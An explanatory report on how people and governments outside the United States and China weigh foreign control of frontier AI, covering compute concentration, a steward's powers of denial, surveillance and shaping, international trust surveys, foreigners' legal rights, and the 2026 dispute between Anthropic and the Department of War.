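# How people outside the leading AI countries weigh a foreign government or foreign company controlling frontier AI

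## Who controls frontier AI, and what can a controller do to people abroad?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such models write, translate, analyse documents, produce software and, increasingly, work through long tasks without supervision. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of them. The six and a half billion people who live elsewhere use frontier AI on terms that a foreign company sets and a foreign government can change. Their governments have begun to treat this as a question of national security as well as trade.

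*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". A dependent state has no frontier developer of its own and relies on foreign models. The label covers both France and Malawi, though France has far more ways to cope.

An AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers, sometimes trillions of them, that training has adjusted until the system gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell hosted access. A user's request travels over the internet to the provider's computers, which run the model and send back the answer.

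Other developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run such an open-weight model on their own machines and keep running it whatever its maker later decides. American companies such as Meta pioneered the practice, and Chinese ones such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The largest of these models need more hardware than most people have. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, or thirty-five AI chips with 80 gigabytes apiece.

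Up to three parties control how a foreign user can use a model. The developer trains it, decides what it should refuse and writes the terms of use. The cloud operator runs the data centre and is often a different company, since most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to *Data on AI Chip Owners* by the research group Epoch AI. The developer's home government has legal authority over the developer, and over the cloud operator too if that company is based in the same country. A foreign company can run the computers even when they are in the user's own country. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists a government cloud in Abu Dhabi, operated by the American company Oracle, that uses more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and keeps sensitive data inside the emirate.

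A frontier model's steward is whoever holds the model and decides who may use it, for what purposes and on what terms. The steward is usually the developer, until its home government takes over some of those decisions.

### How concentrated the industry is

The most widely used figure is that the United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski take this figure from CNAS, and it goes back to an older count by Epoch AI. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing). By its own estimate, its database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI thought the distribution was broadly representative, but it has since retired the database.

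A newer estimate based on customs records, in the October 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, puts 72 per cent of all AI computing power since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. By Epoch AI's median estimate, illegal imports through 2025 would amount to roughly a third of China's total. It is therefore safer to describe the two countries' combined share, 82 per cent by this estimate, as "more than four-fifths" than as "nine-tenths". These shares are based on where the computing power is located, not who owns it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

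Companies in the two countries also developed "virtually all" of the top-ranked models on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes on their answers, as of 30 July 2026, according to CNAS. The Japanese bank MUFG (2026) looked at the site's top forty a week earlier and concluded that the two countries effectively have a duopoly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Californian law's threshold for a frontier model, which is more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training. On published estimates, no developer based in the twenty jurisdictions it studies, which include the European Union, had reached that threshold by 30 July 2026. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere were borderline cases, but both fell short.

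Whether the United States or China leads in the number of models released depends on the list. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025: 79 Chinese, 68 American and 17 from everywhere else. South Korea's science ministry, whose figures appear in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), counts 59 notable American models for that year, 35 Chinese and eight Korean.

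*Artificial Intelligence* also scores the industry on a standard concentration index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. The maximum is 10,000, and anything above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. Grouped by developer, the models of 2025 score about 490, roughly the score of twenty developers with equal shares. Grouped by nationality, models scored 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in 2026 (based on only 23 models, through July), compared with 5,000 for two countries with equal shares. A ministry abroad can therefore choose among many companies, but nearly all of them fall under the same two governments.

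How close China has come to the American frontier matters to outsiders because several of its strongest models are free to download. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that China's Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its results in tests of front-end coding. British and American government testers found a wider gap in hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged twenty with their safeguards switched off for the test. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), a paper on what these tools mean for Africa, describes a similar divide, in which Chinese open-weight models have largely caught up in the broad middle of the market, but the decisive cyber tools are "built, owned, and rationed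 in the United States".

### Four powers over people abroad

Denial is the power to cut users off. For example, a translation bureau in Nairobi that relies on an American model could suddenly lose access and deliver that week's contracts late. The developer might cut users off for its own reasons, such as leaving the market, or because its home government orders it to. According to Brookings, the US government did this in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to bar foreigners from two models.

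Surveillance is the power to read what users send. When a lawyer in São Paulo asks a hosted model to shorten a client's draft settlement, the text goes to a computer that someone else controls. The provider's terms govern how long it stays there, and the law of the provider's country largely determines who else may demand a copy.

Shaping happens through a model's answers. If a teacher in Manila asks for a lesson on the South China Sea, the island names, the choice of facts and the omissions partly depend on decisions the developer made in training, and thirty pupils copy down the result. Much shaping has nothing to do with politics, and some of it protects people. Schwab and colleagues observe that training establishes a model's capabilities and that every system built on the model inherits them. They give the example of sexual imagery of children, where training data and safety tuning determine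 whether a model can generate it, wherever the user lives.

Whoever controls a frontier model has a head start when they can use its capabilities or findings before others can. If a new model finds a flaw in an operating system that banks use worldwide, banks with access to the model can fix the flaw this week, while a savings bank in Peru without access stays exposed to theft until somebody warns it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that an early version of its strongest model had, on its own, found critical flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) reports that the company extended access to that model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Limiting access has a legitimate purpose, since criminals could use the same model to find the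 same flaws, but banks outside those fifteen countries still have to wait.

Users notice denial at once. The other three powers may leave no trace that users could find, so people can suspect their use more easily but have more trouble proving it.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

Scholars of world politics were familiar with denial and surveillance before frontier AI. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) examined how states use global networks against one another. They argue that these networks grow lopsided. For example, banks join the messaging service that other banks already use, which makes it more attractive to the next bank, and in time most traffic passes through a few hubs, chiefly in the United States and other advanced economies. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over a hub and suitable institutions at home can put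 it to other uses. It can gather the information that flows through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. It can also limit and penalise other countries' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

The condition about domestic institutions explains the difference between the two cases. Over SWIFT, the service through which banks arrange international transfers, the United States could both obtain information and shut other states out, as long as its allies agreed. Over the internet, it could make companies hand over information even without its allies, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be shut out. Hosted AI now looks more like payments than like the internet in this respect, because Washington found a legal way to cut off access in June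 2026, though unlike with SWIFT, it did not need its allies' consent.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI fits Farrell and Newman's 2019 theory, except that the hub is "a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them" rather than a network. This difference matters more than they acknowledge. A bank that leaves SWIFT has trouble reaching the banks that stayed, but a translation bureau that switches models loses some quality and some weeks to adjustment, and its clients don't have to switch with it. Farrell and Newman doubt that their theory applies to commodities that have many suppliers and don't need a network. They treat reliance on a single foreign supplier with no substitute as a separate source of power, which scholars have studied for longer. Frontier AI seems closer to that kind of dependence.

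If so, how much a cut-off harms outsiders depends on how good the next-best model is. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and the open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, a cut-off disrupts outsiders only briefly, but a large and growing premium gives Washington both the means and the motive to ration the best models and leaves outsiders without a comparable alternative.

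SWIFT carries messages that banks have written, whereas an AI model writes the messages itself, so whoever controls the model can shape what people read. A model can also produce discoveries, which its holder may see first. But a controller has less power over an open-weight model, because other countries can download it and keep their own copy, which they can't do with SWIFT.

### One hospital, three arrangements

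A hypothetical 400-bed public hospital in a dependent country wants a model to summarise patient records, draft letters to family doctors, warn of dangerous drug combinations and monitor the hospital's network for intruders.

A hospital that buys hosted access to an American model is exposed to all four powers. The developer, the cloud operator or the US government can end the service, and a contract may be little help. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the businesses and public bodies in allied countries that lost access in June 2026 had no contractual remedy. Every request sends patient records outside the hospital. The provider can replace the model with a new version overnight, so a drug warning that appeared one day could be missing the next without anyone at the hospital knowing why. If the provider reserves its strongest security model for selected customers, the hospital may have to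 defend its systems with a weaker one. Moving the service to a data centre inside the hospital's country changes where the records are stored, but the operator is still subject to the US government.

A hosted Chinese model is subject to the same four powers, with Beijing in Washington's place. If the gap that testers found in July 2026 persists, the hospital would also trail users of the best American models on security work. It may not be free to choose a Chinese model anyway. Brookings lists hospital systems among the settings where the operator's legal jurisdiction is itself a requirement, and warns that regulators, security services and insurers may find a Chinese controller in a critical process unacceptable at any price. If they do not object, the hospital could subscribe to both an American and a Chinese model. Denial would then be a much smaller worry, because two rival governments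 would have to cut the hospital off at the same time to stop its work, but patient records would go to two foreign controllers.

If the hospital runs a downloaded model on its own machines, nobody abroad can withdraw that copy, and the records stay in the building as long as the hospital keeps its network secure. But the maker can still keep its next version closed, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future generations of Chinese models. Suppliers abroad could also withhold replacement chips. Nvidia alone supplies 45 per cent of the national AI infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks.

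The developer keeps nearly all of its power to shape a downloaded model. The health ministry can train the model further on national guidelines and in the local language, but the tendencies and gaps from its original training remain. The developer also keeps its head start, because the hospital's defences depend on a model that trails the frontier. Attackers can download the same model, and the government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

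Few hospitals could run a model of that size on their own machines. A smaller open-weight model would run on a modest rack of servers, with some loss of quality. The hospital could instead run the large model in a rented data centre, but if a foreign company owns the data centre, that company and its government regain the power to switch the model off and look at the hospital's records, regardless of who made the weights.

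## Whom do people around the world trust with AI?

A health ministry's choice among such arrangements depends partly on whom voters trust. The broadest evidence comes from a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The resulting report, *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), found that people tend to trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI more than they trust the United States, and the United States more than China.

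### Twenty-five countries in 2025

Pew asked 28,333 adults in 24 countries how much they trusted the United States, China, the EU and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". It interviewed them between January and April 2025, by telephone in thirteen countries, face to face in ten and through an online panel in Australia. It also put the question to 3,605 Americans in March. Pew counts the answers "a lot" and "some" as trust, and "not too much" and "none at all" as distrust. People could also say they were not sure.

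The left half of the table gives Pew's medians, the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked. The right half repeats the calculation for the 14 countries outside Europe and the United States, using the same country results. Net scores are trust minus distrust.

| Trusted to regulate AI | Trust (25 countries) | Distrust | Net | Trust (14 countries) | Distrust | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
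| Own country | 55% | 32% | +23 | 57.5% | 28.5% | +29 |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | +19 | 48.5% | 31% | +17.5 |
| United States | 37% | 48% | −11 | 45.5% | 34% | +11.5 |
| China | 27% | 60% | −33 | 32% | 48.5% | −16.5 |

The median counts every country equally, so Greece has as much weight as India, and ten of the 25 countries are European. In the fourteen countries outside Europe and the United States, the EU's lead over the United States is three points rather than sixteen, and the US net score is positive. In eight of those fourteen, including India, South Korea and Brazil, more people trust the United States than the EU. The popular summary that the world trusts the EU over the United States on AI mostly reflects the views of Europeans, Canadians and Australians.

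Trust in one's own country ranges from 89 per cent in India, where 71 per cent have "a lot" of it, to 22 per cent in Greece. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar average, 54 per cent, for trust in one's own government to regulate AI responsibly. On that measure, Singapore is at 81 per cent, and the United States, whose government has the most power over frontier AI, is last at 31 per cent.

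Trust in the United States to handle AI is highest in Nigeria (79 per cent), Israel (70), India (64) and Kenya (62). Majorities in South Korea, Hungary and Indonesia also trust it. Trust is lowest in France (21), Turkey (23), Mexico (24) and Sweden (25). It can be low even in allied countries, such as Canada (33) and Australia (30). Trust in China is highest in Nigeria (79), Indonesia (64), Kenya (61) and South Africa (57), and lowest in Japan (7).

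More people trust the United States than China with AI in 16 of the 24 foreign countries. China leads in Mexico, Indonesia, Turkey, South Africa and Argentina, and the two are within a point of each other in Italy, Kenya and Nigeria. Sampling error could account for several of the smaller leads. Most Nigerians, Kenyans and Indonesians trust both powers, while most French people and Australians trust neither. Among Nigerians, 46 per cent trust Nigeria, far fewer than trust either power.

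### What predicts trust

People who like a country tend to trust it on AI. In Turkey, 57 per cent of those with a favourable view of the United States trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Poushter and colleagues found the same pattern for the United States in every other country surveyed, and for China in all 25 countries. In Poland, 61 per cent of people who view the EU favourably trust it to regulate AI, compared with 17 per cent of those who don't.

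Age makes the most difference to trust in China on AI. In 19 countries, adults under 35 trust China more than adults over 50 do. In Spain, 54 per cent of the younger group trust it, against 21 per cent of the older group. Better-educated people trust the EU more than less-educated people do in 19 countries. Trust in the United States varies with political views. In 15 countries, people on the right trust it more than people on the left do, by 53 to 15 per cent in Australia. In Germany, 43 per cent of people who favour the right-wing populist AfD trust the EU on AI, against 78 per cent of everyone else. People who are enthusiastic about AI also tend to have more trust in almost anyone who might regulate it. In Brazil, 58 per cent of people who are mainly excited about AI trust the United States, against 30 per cent of those who are mainly worried.

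Knowledge of how these powers regulate AI probably plays a small part in whom people trust. In Kenya, 49 per cent of respondents had heard nothing about AI, yet 80 per cent gave a definite opinion on whether the United States could regulate it. At least 29 per cent must therefore have judged American regulation of a technology they knew only from the interviewer's one-sentence description. The same calculation gives at least 30 per cent in Indonesia. These people presumably answered a simpler question, whether they can rely on the United States.

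If so, trust on AI should rise and fall with foreign policy. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, polled 19,481 Europeans in May 2026. Majorities in every country doubted that the United States would help if their country were attacked, according to CBS News' *Just 1 in 10 Europeans now view the U.S. as an ally*. European trust in Washington on AI has probably fallen since Pew's interviews, though the European poll didn't ask about AI.

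### Trusting a regulator and trusting a holder

Pew asked only about regulating AI, so its results are a poor guide to whom people would trust as a steward of it. A regulator makes rules for other people's systems, while a steward has the powers of denial, surveillance and shaping, as well as a head start. The EU, for example, has no frontier developer, so a Kenyan who trusts it to write sensible rules hasn't said whether it should run the model her bank uses.

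For the United States, the question is ambiguous in another way. People who trust Washington to regulate AI effectively may mean that it will keep American companies in check, but they may expect it to do so mainly for Americans, since the question doesn't specify who should benefit. Others may distrust Washington because it regulates too little, yet still be happy to buy from American companies. Trust in the United States as a holder of frontier AI could therefore be higher or lower than 37 per cent.

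A June 2026 poll by the London consultancy Public First comes closer, since it asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whose models they trusted. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, respondents trusted models from their own country most, then Japan's, with American models just behind. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust, even though clear majorities in eleven of the countries thought China was ahead of the United States in capability. Few people outside Japan can have used a Japanese model, so here too respondents seem to have rated the country rather than its models.

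Only 19 per cent of the non-Americans said they did not trust an American model, far below the 48 per cent who distrusted the United States as a regulator a year earlier. The two polls covered different countries and used different questions, but a gap this wide suggests that people judge an American model separately from the American government. They may also judge it separately from the company that makes it. *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, found that people trust their chatbots but not the companies that produce them. It draws on three rounds of international surveys that CIP ran between March and August 2025.

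Most people who told Public First that they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. More than three-quarters of all respondents also thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, which is often impossible with hosted access to a foreign model. High usage is therefore weak evidence of consent, since people may use these models only because the alternatives are worse.

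Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked directly whom people would trust to control AI, but surveyed only Americans. In March and April 2025, they asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. The researchers read it as having no opinion, though some respondents may have meant it literally. Among those who named an arrangement, more than half chose either a public-private or a multinational partnership.

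The more important Americans thought it was to monitor advanced AI, the more they favoured a multinational partnership. With each extra point on a ten-point scale of importance, the odds of choosing a partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23 per cent, and the odds of choosing a foreign government fell by about 31 per cent. So Americans who take the risks seriously are especially unwilling to have advanced AI controlled from abroad, as it already is for everyone outside the United States and China. Those who worried about Chinese leadership tended instead to favour the US government and American firms.

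There are no good data on whom people in dependent countries would want in control of a frontier model. None of these surveys asked them to choose among an American company, the US government, a Chinese company, the Chinese government, an international body, and their own government with a weaker model.

### Companies, governments and international bodies

The best comparison of overseers again concerns regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each respondent pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, which put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. They varied these features independently so they could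 measure how much each one affected people's choices.

Safety mattered most. Proposals that put it first won about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that favoured innovation. Governments beat firms, and international rules beat national ones, by only about three points each. An otherwise average international proposal would win only about 51 or 52 of every 100 contests against national rivals.

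The overall lean toward international rules came entirely from respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. In the two AI powers, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg point to similar findings on trade and the environment, where people's views tend to match their country's competitive position. People who already have a say over frontier AI through their own government have less to gain from sharing that say with other countries.

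Firms had little support as regulators, though they had more in the poorer countries. The Chinese, Germans, British and Americans preferred governments to firms. Indians and South Africans had no significant preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms, possibly because people look to private bodies where the state has less capacity to regulate.

"International" could mean a United Nations agency, a treaty or a deal between the United States and its allies, and supporters of international rules might disagree once a specific institution is named. Polls on general trust in institutions give a rough idea of how much people would trust each candidate at first. GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis* compares global companies, national governments, scientific institutions, charities and the UN. Global companies are among the least trusted, while scientific institutions and charities are trusted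 more than business and government. Trust in all of them, including the UN, fell between 2024 and 2025. GlobeScan asked about institutions in general, so people who trust a scientific body might still consider it unsuitable to own a frontier model.

### What Europeans told pollsters in 2026

Europeans feared a cut-off before one happened. In a survey that the pollsters SWG and Polling Europe presented to members of the European Parliament in March 2026, 86 per cent of respondents thought the United States might suddenly restrict Europe's access to digital services, and 59 per cent called it a real risk already. These figures come from BB.lv's *Can Trump Disconnect the Internet for Europe?* (2026), a Latvian report that relies on another outlet's account of a Politico story and does not give the sample size, so they are best taken as a sign that the fear was common.

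The polls on dependence are more reliable. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey of February and March 2026, 82 per cent of respondents supported reducing dependence on technology from outside the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's edge in AI clouded by gaps in tech and talent* (2026). In March, YouGov polled more than 1,000 people in each of France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland. Scott (2026), in *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*, reports that about 60 per cent thought it a good idea to replace American services such as data storage and video calls with European ones, and 13 per cent thought it a bad idea. But 41 per cent considered it unrealistic, while 40 per cent considered it realistic. Germans were the most pessimistic, with 51 per cent calling it unrealistic, though only 12 per cent opposed it.

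Support falls when pollsters mention cost. In the Eurobarometer survey, 58 per cent were willing to move to an EU-based provider at a slightly higher price, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (Trindade Pereira, 2026) gives country results ranging from 76 per cent in Denmark to 35 per cent in Estonia, with Bulgaria and the Czech Republic at 45 per cent. A researcher Trindade Pereira interviewed attributes some of the urgency in Denmark to American threats against Greenland, and says people in some eastern countries see digital tools as a commodity rather than critical infrastructure.

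Another YouGov survey, *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (April 2026), suggests a very different mood. It asked people in the same five countries to name up to two things that mattered most when they chose a technology provider. Between 40 and 45 per cent chose price, and similar shares chose quality. Far fewer chose having a headquarters in the EU or an allied country, from 4 per cent in Spain to 14 per cent in Germany. Majorities in all five countries thought Europeans should be free to pick a provider from anywhere in the world.

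The file's name suggests that the client was BSA, a trade association for software companies, and the wording favored its members. The headquarters option grouped the EU with "an allied country", which for many respondents would include the United States. The question about free choice included the assumption that all providers follow EU rules, which removes one of the main reasons to care where a provider comes from.

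Polish surveys show how much a question's wording can change the result. Digital Poland Foundation's *Seven out of ten Poles are willing to pay extra* (2026) reports that 71 per cent would pay more for Polish or European technology. In YouGov's April poll, 67 per cent of Poles wanted a free choice of provider, and 7 per cent gave the provider's headquarters as a leading consideration. The answers are compatible, because a person can be willing to pay a little extra for a European service and still object to a ban on others. But the YouGov results make the 71 per cent a poor forecast of what Poles will buy.

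In a survey by the German digital association Bitkom, 62 per cent of respondents said they would accept short-term disadvantages for digital independence, but 55 per cent found switching to European providers too cumbersome. Only 6 per cent used a European AI application or chatbot, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

Most of these polls concern email, cloud storage and other services for which a European substitute may be nearly as good. With frontier AI, switching also means using a weaker model. A person's willingness to pay slightly more for a European mailbox doesn't show whether she would accept a coding assistant that fails more often or a less secure hospital network.

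All the European polls above with known interview dates were also conducted before the American cut-off of June 2026. Later evidence is thinner. In August, TechRadar's *75 percent of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* reported on a survey of 1,500 British, French and German businesses. Over half said they would not survive more than a day without American cloud and digital services, which is hard to take literally. Proton, which commissioned the survey, sells alternatives to those services. In December, Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) reported a poll on whether people trusted large technology companies to protect their data. That poll concerned distrust of companies over surveillance and did not measure how many Europeans changed their minds about the US government after it used its power to deny them access.

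## What rights and what say do foreigners have over the country that holds the AI?

People abroad have few ways to hold the US or Chinese government to account over AI. They can't vote in either country. US law also bars most foreign nationals from giving money to American election campaigns, and a federal court upheld the ban in 2011 on the ground that a country may exclude foreigners from its democratic self-government. Their rights and influence therefore depend on what the government and companies of the country that holds the AI choose to grant them.

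### How far constitutions reach

In 1986, American drug agents without an American warrant searched two homes in Mexico belonging to René Verdugo-Urquidez, a Mexican citizen in US custody in California. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not protect him. The amendment protects "the people", which Chief Justice William Rehnquist took to mean members of the national community and others with enough connection to the country. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who cast the fifth vote for that opinion, relied more on how impractical warrants would be abroad. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that a government that expects foreigners to obey its laws must obey its own constitution when it investigates them.

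The Court ruled similarly on speech in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020). Congress had required organisations to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution if they wanted its money to fight HIV abroad. In 2013, the Court held that this condition violated the free speech of American organisations. In 2020, it allowed the condition for their foreign affiliates, even those with the same name and mission, because foreign citizens abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. The majority left room for exceptions in places that the United States fully controls, such as Guantánamo Bay.

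A woman in Nairobi who uses a hosted American model may be sending her words to a computer in Virginia, but that doesn't give her protection under the US Constitution. In 2016, a federal appeals court considered emails the government had collected inside the United States under Section 702, a law on surveillance of foreigners abroad. The court held that the target's location mattered rather than where the search took place.

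Foreigners inside the United States are better placed to bring a legal challenge than those abroad. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the June 2026 cut-off applied to every foreign national, including those in the country. An Indian engineer in San Francisco could at least have brought a constitutional claim, while one in Bengaluru who lost the same models on the same day could not.

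People abroad can still sue an American company for breach of contract, and Congress can give them rights by statute. The Judicial Redress Act of 2015 lets citizens of designated countries sue over some misuse of their personal data. But Congress can repeal such rights without answering to the people who lose them. International law adds little protection. The United States ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, which protects privacy, in 1992, but it maintains that the treaty obliges it only toward people on its territory.

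On paper, China offers foreigners something similar. Its constitution protects the lawful rights of foreigners within Chinese territory, and its 2021 law on personal information applies to data processed in China, whatever the person's nationality. A Brazilian whose chats end up on a server in Hangzhou has some rights under that law. But Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating the constitution, and state bodies don't have to tell people they are handling their data if telling them would hinder official work. The gap between citizens and foreigners is smaller than in the United States, mainly because Chinese citizens also have little say over their government.

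European law goes furthest in protecting people abroad. In 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated the privacy rights of two men who lived outside the country, because British agencies had intercepted and searched communications in Britain. These rulings would help against surveillance but not against being denied access to AI, since neither gives anyone abroad a right to use a European model. Europe also has no frontier developer, so these protections are less useful to a Kenyan than they would be if frontier AI were controlled from Paris.

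American companies have constitutional rights, including free speech and due process, so a company could in principle defend its foreign users in an American court. In 2026, a leading developer went to court over its government's use of AI, but the limits it was defending did not cover foreign users.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

US officials used Anthropic's Claude models on the government's classified networks for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The contract terms ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes a later court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), ordered officials to write "any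 lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept.

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive refused to drop two limits, against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. The government could profile someone in Lagos the same way. But the limit on domestic surveillance did not cover the roughly 96 per cent of people who live outside the United States, and Amodei expressly supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions".

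The limit on weapons did not mention nationality, and people abroad would have benefited most from it, since American weapons are mostly aimed at them. But Amodei's reason for it was that current systems are too unreliable, and he wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence. The limit also allowed many other military uses. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's AI Blind Spot*, Claude suggested coordinates and prioritised strikes during the American and Israeli attack on Iran.

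The government argued that an elected administration should command the military. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Neither his denial nor Anthropic's limit mentioned people who aren't Americans.

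The administration then punished the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk.

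OpenAI took the contract that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes" but forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The company argues that its protections are stronger than Anthropic's because it runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and keeps its security-cleared staff involved. On 2 March, it added a ban on intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including through data that the government buys. For everyone else, the agreement relies on existing law and on directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". People abroad get one indirect benefit, because intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which conducts much of America's overseas surveillance, can't use OpenAI's services without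 a new agreement, which could be classified.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with Anthropic inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

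The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that she thought the law was meant for hostile saboteurs, not for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By September, the Pentagon had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified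 AI work off Anthropic's models.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would give people abroad no protection from American surveillance. It would only establish that a company may insist on limits without the government labelling it a security risk, and the government could still decline to buy from it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. A company that wanted to extend its surveillance limit to foreigners would probably have to give up its federal business.

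### What people outside the United States said

Writing from Amsterdam, Irion (2026) argues in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* that limits protecting only Americans make the rest of the world "a legitimate target of AI-enabled mass surveillance". She wants binding international rules and wants the EU to insist that its citizens' data get the same safeguards as Americans'. Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, argues in *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* that the companies treat non-American users as "acceptable collateral". It says no consumer company would dare publish a privacy policy that protected only its American customers.

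It is reasonable to treat domestic surveillance as a special case, because a government can arrest and tax its own citizens, and it may become impossible to remove if it can watch voters and the opposition closely enough. But it can also do things to foreigners that it can't lawfully do to citizens at home, such as bombing them, and foreigners can't vote it out. These are reasons for strict rules on domestic surveillance, but not for leaving mass surveillance abroad without any limit. A limit on *mass* surveillance of anyone would still let intelligence agencies investigate particular suspects.

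A limit that applies regardless of nationality might also be easier to enforce. Privacy International quotes Amodei's remark that a model doesn't know whether the data it is analysing are domestic or foreign. If he is right, a limit based on nationality works only when the government has sorted the data correctly beforehand, and Americans are exposed to its mistakes too.

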